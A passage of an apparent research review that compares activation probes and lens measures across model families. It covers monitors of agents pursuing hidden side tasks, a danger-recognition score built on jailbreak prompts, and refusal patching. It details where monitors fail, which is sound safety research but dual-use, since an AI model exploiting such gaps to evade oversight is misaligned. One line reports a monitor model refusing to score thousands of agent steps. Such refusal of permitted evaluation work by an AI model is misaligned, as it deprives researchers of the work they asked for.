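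Differences between chat templates also complicated the comparison. The study measured the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, but this measure was unusable on GPT-OSS because that model's template leaves almost no probability on "True" or "False" at that position. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the measure worked but stayed between 0.565 and 0.890 even for deceptive answers, while the model's verbal estimate for the same answers was between 0.17 and 0.56. A low score would therefore mean something different for each of the three families.

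### Rankings that reverse with the probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing nine models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, three of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. They trained all the probes on the shared FIBS texts and then monitored agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of tool-using tasks. In half the episodes, the agent had a hidden side task as well as its ordinary one. After every step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and scored the answer as in the FIBS recipe. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the first step that served the side task, and the researchers counted that step and all later ones as positives.

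In both families with several model sizes, every probe did far worse on the smallest model. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the Qwen2.5 results, because the training texts were the same for every model. It is still imperfect because each agent produced its own test episodes, and a small agent may pursue a side task less competently.

The comparison between families depends heavily on the probe. Besides the averaged linear probes, the researchers used three other designs. The MLP version replaces each single-layer linear probe with a small neural network, the axial probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, and the EFC probe summarises how activations vary together over tokens. The table compares the largest Nemotron model with Kimi K3. The AUROC columns use the same held-out FIBS texts for both models, and the detection columns give the share of positive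 SHADE-Arena steps each probe caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | AUROC, Nemotron-3 Ultra | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Detection, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Detection, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9688 | 0.9230 | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP | 0.9823 | 0.9173 | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Axial | 0.9985 | 0.9988 | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| EFC | 0.9978 | 0.9985 | 29.1% | 64.5% |

(For the linear and MLP probes, the AUROC is the mean over the six single-layer probes.)

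On the shared texts, the linear and MLP probes work better on Nemotron-3 Ultra than on Kimi K3, while the two larger probe designs score within 0.001 of each other on the two models. Both models evidently contain the information, but single-layer probes extract it more easily from Nemotron. On the agents' own episodes, the choice of probe reverses the ranking. An evaluator using linear probes would conclude that Nemotron is almost three times as easy to monitor as Kimi, while one using the EFC probe would conclude that Kimi is more than twice as easy to monitor as Nemotron.

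Even the lead on shared text may come partly from how the probes were fitted. The linear probes' loss was still falling at the highest learning rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried, so those probes hadn't reached their best performance. If one model's activations allow faster fitting, its probe will look better when training stops early. They also tuned the training settings on the largest Qwen3.5 model and used them for every other model. This lowered scores only slightly in most cases, but the MLP probe on Kimi K3 would have scored 0.9456 instead of 0.9173 with the best settings for that model.

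The choice of benchmark matters as well. In BashArena, where agents with high privileges carry out tasks on a computer system, the EFC probe caught 92% of positive steps for Kimi K3, 73% for the largest Qwen3.5 and 66% for Nemotron-3 Ultra. The order changed in SHADE-Arena, where the probe caught 73.0% for Qwen, 64.5% for Kimi K3 and 29.1% for Nemotron. Both tests used the same probe, training data and models, but they used different follow-up questions, and the BashArena figures cover only about a quarter of the steps.

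The data for the probes also differed between agents. In BashArena, 29% of Nemotron-3 Ultra's steps came after the start of a side task, compared with 43% for Kimi K3 and 45% for Qwen. All these steps count as positives, however long ago the agent did anything wrong. If an agent finishes its side task early and then keeps working for a long time, the probe therefore has to detect a lie about something far back in the conversation at many steps.

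Only Kimi K3's template keeps earlier reasoning by default. No fixed adjustment can correct for this difference between templates, because the effect of keeping the reasoning varies by model and by test. When the researchers kept it for Nemotron in SHADE-Arena, AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the middle one, and changed by less than 0.02 on the largest. In their test with hints, keeping the reasoning raised every probe's score.

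Comparing detectors on the same agent avoids most of these problems, because both detectors score the same episodes. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more positive steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor reading the agent's actions. This is good evidence that a probe can add something to text monitoring for that agent. The study's tests on hidden goals provide less evidence about families, since all eight trained models in those tests were versions of one base model, Qwen3.6-27B.

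### Counting danger words with the J-lens

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) proposes JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), a measure designed for comparing models. JADR uses the J-lens to test whether a model recognises a dangerous request before it starts to answer.

The dangerous prompts are 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks. The safe ones come from XSTest and OKTest, which collect harmless requests with alarming wording, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. JADR runs each prompt through the model once and stops at the last token before the reply. At every layer, it lists the 100 words that the J-lens ranks highest and counts how many belong to a fixed list of safety words, which covers refusal, risk and illegality. It adds these counts over the layers to get one total for each prompt:

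$$T(p)=\sum_{\ell}c(p,\ell)$$

The main score, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC of these totals, with dangerous prompts as the positive cases. The paper's printed formula omits the half credit for ties, so a model that never produced a safety word would score 0 instead of 0.5.

A second list contains words that suggest willingness to comply, and gives a score called ComplAUC. Prosvirnin and colleagues combine the two when they study quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory:

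$$\text{Safety Headroom}=\text{SafetyAUC}-(\text{ComplAUC}-0.5)$$

Suppose a model has a SafetyAUC of 0.9 and a ComplAUC of 0.3, which gives a headroom of 1.1. If quantisation leaves SafetyAUC unchanged but raises ComplAUC to 0.6, the headroom falls to 0.8. The model still detects danger as well as before, but compliance words are now more common on dangerous prompts than on safe ones.

The method takes little compute because it needs one pass over the prompt instead of a full answer and a second model to grade it. Prosvirnin and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, to two other versions of the 4B model (one "uncensored" and one with extra safety training), and to Gemma 2 9B. They report that SafetyAUC shows a statistically significant difference between models with strong and weak safety mechanisms, and that quantisation affects the models differently.

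To check SafetyAUC against behaviour, they also generated answers and scored their harmfulness with StrongREJECT's own grader. They expect the two measures to disagree in some cases, since a model may detect danger and still comply. That is plausible, but it weakens the check. Agreement would support SafetyAUC, but disagreement could mean either that the model complied despite detecting danger or that SafetyAUC is wrong.

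The word list makes this harder to sort out. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal representation without suppressing the harmfulness one. Yet their safety list combines words for both. At the last token before the reply, words like "cannot" may only show that the model is about to refuse.

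### Does a rank score make models comparable?

Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that SafetyAUC is comparable across models with different tokenizers, depths and vocabularies because it depends only on the order of the totals. This holds when the differences leave that order unchanged, but a different tokenizer or depth can change it.

Suppose a model's totals are 5 and 4 for two dangerous prompts and 1 and 2 for two safe ones, so its SafetyAUC is 1. A second model represents the same concepts, but its tokenizer splits "illegal" into pieces, so the J-lens can't read that word. If "illegal" accounted for all four counts on the second dangerous prompt, the second model's total for that prompt is 0. With the other totals unchanged, its SafetyAUC is 0.5.

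Depth can change the score too. Suppose that at every layer the count is higher on dangerous prompts by $\delta$ standard deviations, and that counts follow a normal distribution and vary independently between layers. The score for a model with $L$ layers is then

$$\text{SafetyAUC}=\Phi\big(\delta\sqrt{L/2}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta=0.2$, a 28-layer model such as Qwen3-1.7B would score 0.77 and a 42-layer model such as Gemma 2 9B would score 0.82, though each layer is equally informative in both. Real layers are strongly correlated, so the actual effect should be smaller. It could also go the other way if the extra layers are early ones, where the J-lens is noisy.

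Prosvirnin and colleagues fixed the word list before computing the scores, but they included only word forms that had appeared in the J-lens readouts of the models being evaluated. Five of the six models are Qwen3 variants, so the list may fit Qwen's vocabulary better than Gemma's. A new model from another family could score lower only because it uses different word forms.

Gemma 2 9B is the only model outside the Qwen3 family, and it differs from the others in normalisation, tokenizer, depth and training. The RepBench scores suggest that a low SafetyAUC for Gemma could simply reflect a weaker lens. A conventional probe on the same prompts would help check this.

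The most informative comparisons are between the three 4B versions of Qwen3, which share an architecture and a tokenizer, and between precision levels of the same model. The vocabulary and the number of layers are the same within each comparison, so a change in the score is more likely to reflect the model itself. These comparisons fit the paper's main purpose of finding out whether quantisation or fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety.

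Prosvirnin and colleagues fit their lens by averaging the Jacobian over 100 prompts. They say the original J-lens paper recommends this number, but that paper fitted its own lenses on 1,000. Using a tenth as many prompts makes the sampling error of the average about three times as large. This may not matter for a count of words in the top 100, but their confidence intervals don't include this error because they resampled only the test prompts and kept the lens fixed. Fitting two lenses on separate sets of 100 prompts would show how much the score depends on the sample.

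### Refusal in Llama and OLMo

Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B intervenes on the models by patching them, while most such comparisons only read them. After the correction for when each model commits to refusing, the clearest remaining difference was that a small set of moral directions accounted for about twice as much of the patch's effect in Llama as in OLMo. This suggests that Llama's refusals depend more on those directions, or that OLMo had not yet represented the request along them by layer 12.

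The evidence that these families differ in refusal therefore comes from one measure in one pair of models. Differences in safety training seem at least as likely as normalisation to explain the result.

### What developers and evaluators publish

Developers still monitor their models mainly through text. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the leading methods as text classifiers and models that review an agent's actions and reasoning, citing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents as an example. Some companies have developed probes for production, but the designs differ. Google's work on probes for Gemini changes how a probe combines tokens so that it can handle long conversations, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ joins activations from several layers and scores the text as it arrives. Given how much the choice of probe affected the ranking of Nemotron and Kimi K3,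 scores from these two systems would not be comparable even if both companies published them for the same conversations.

In their safety reports, developers present evidence from the internals of their own models. For example, Anthropic's interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 describe what the model represents during destructive actions, but include no equivalent measurement of a competitor's model. No public system card seems to report an internal measurement that another developer has also made in the same way, and no public commitment to outside evaluation seems to require such a measurement.

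Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to such a comparison, with its test of lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. Public weights let the researchers run the same detectors on models from several developers. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models, which return only text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used three closed models as text monitors, and even in that role Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the 21,720 steps taken by the largest Qwen3.5 agent.

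An outside evaluator could make the missing comparison if two companies gave them access to their models' activations and permission to run the same texts through both models and publish the results together. Otherwise, each company could truthfully report a probe score of 0.95 using its own choice of layer, token and test set, and outsiders could not tell whether the two scores were comparable.
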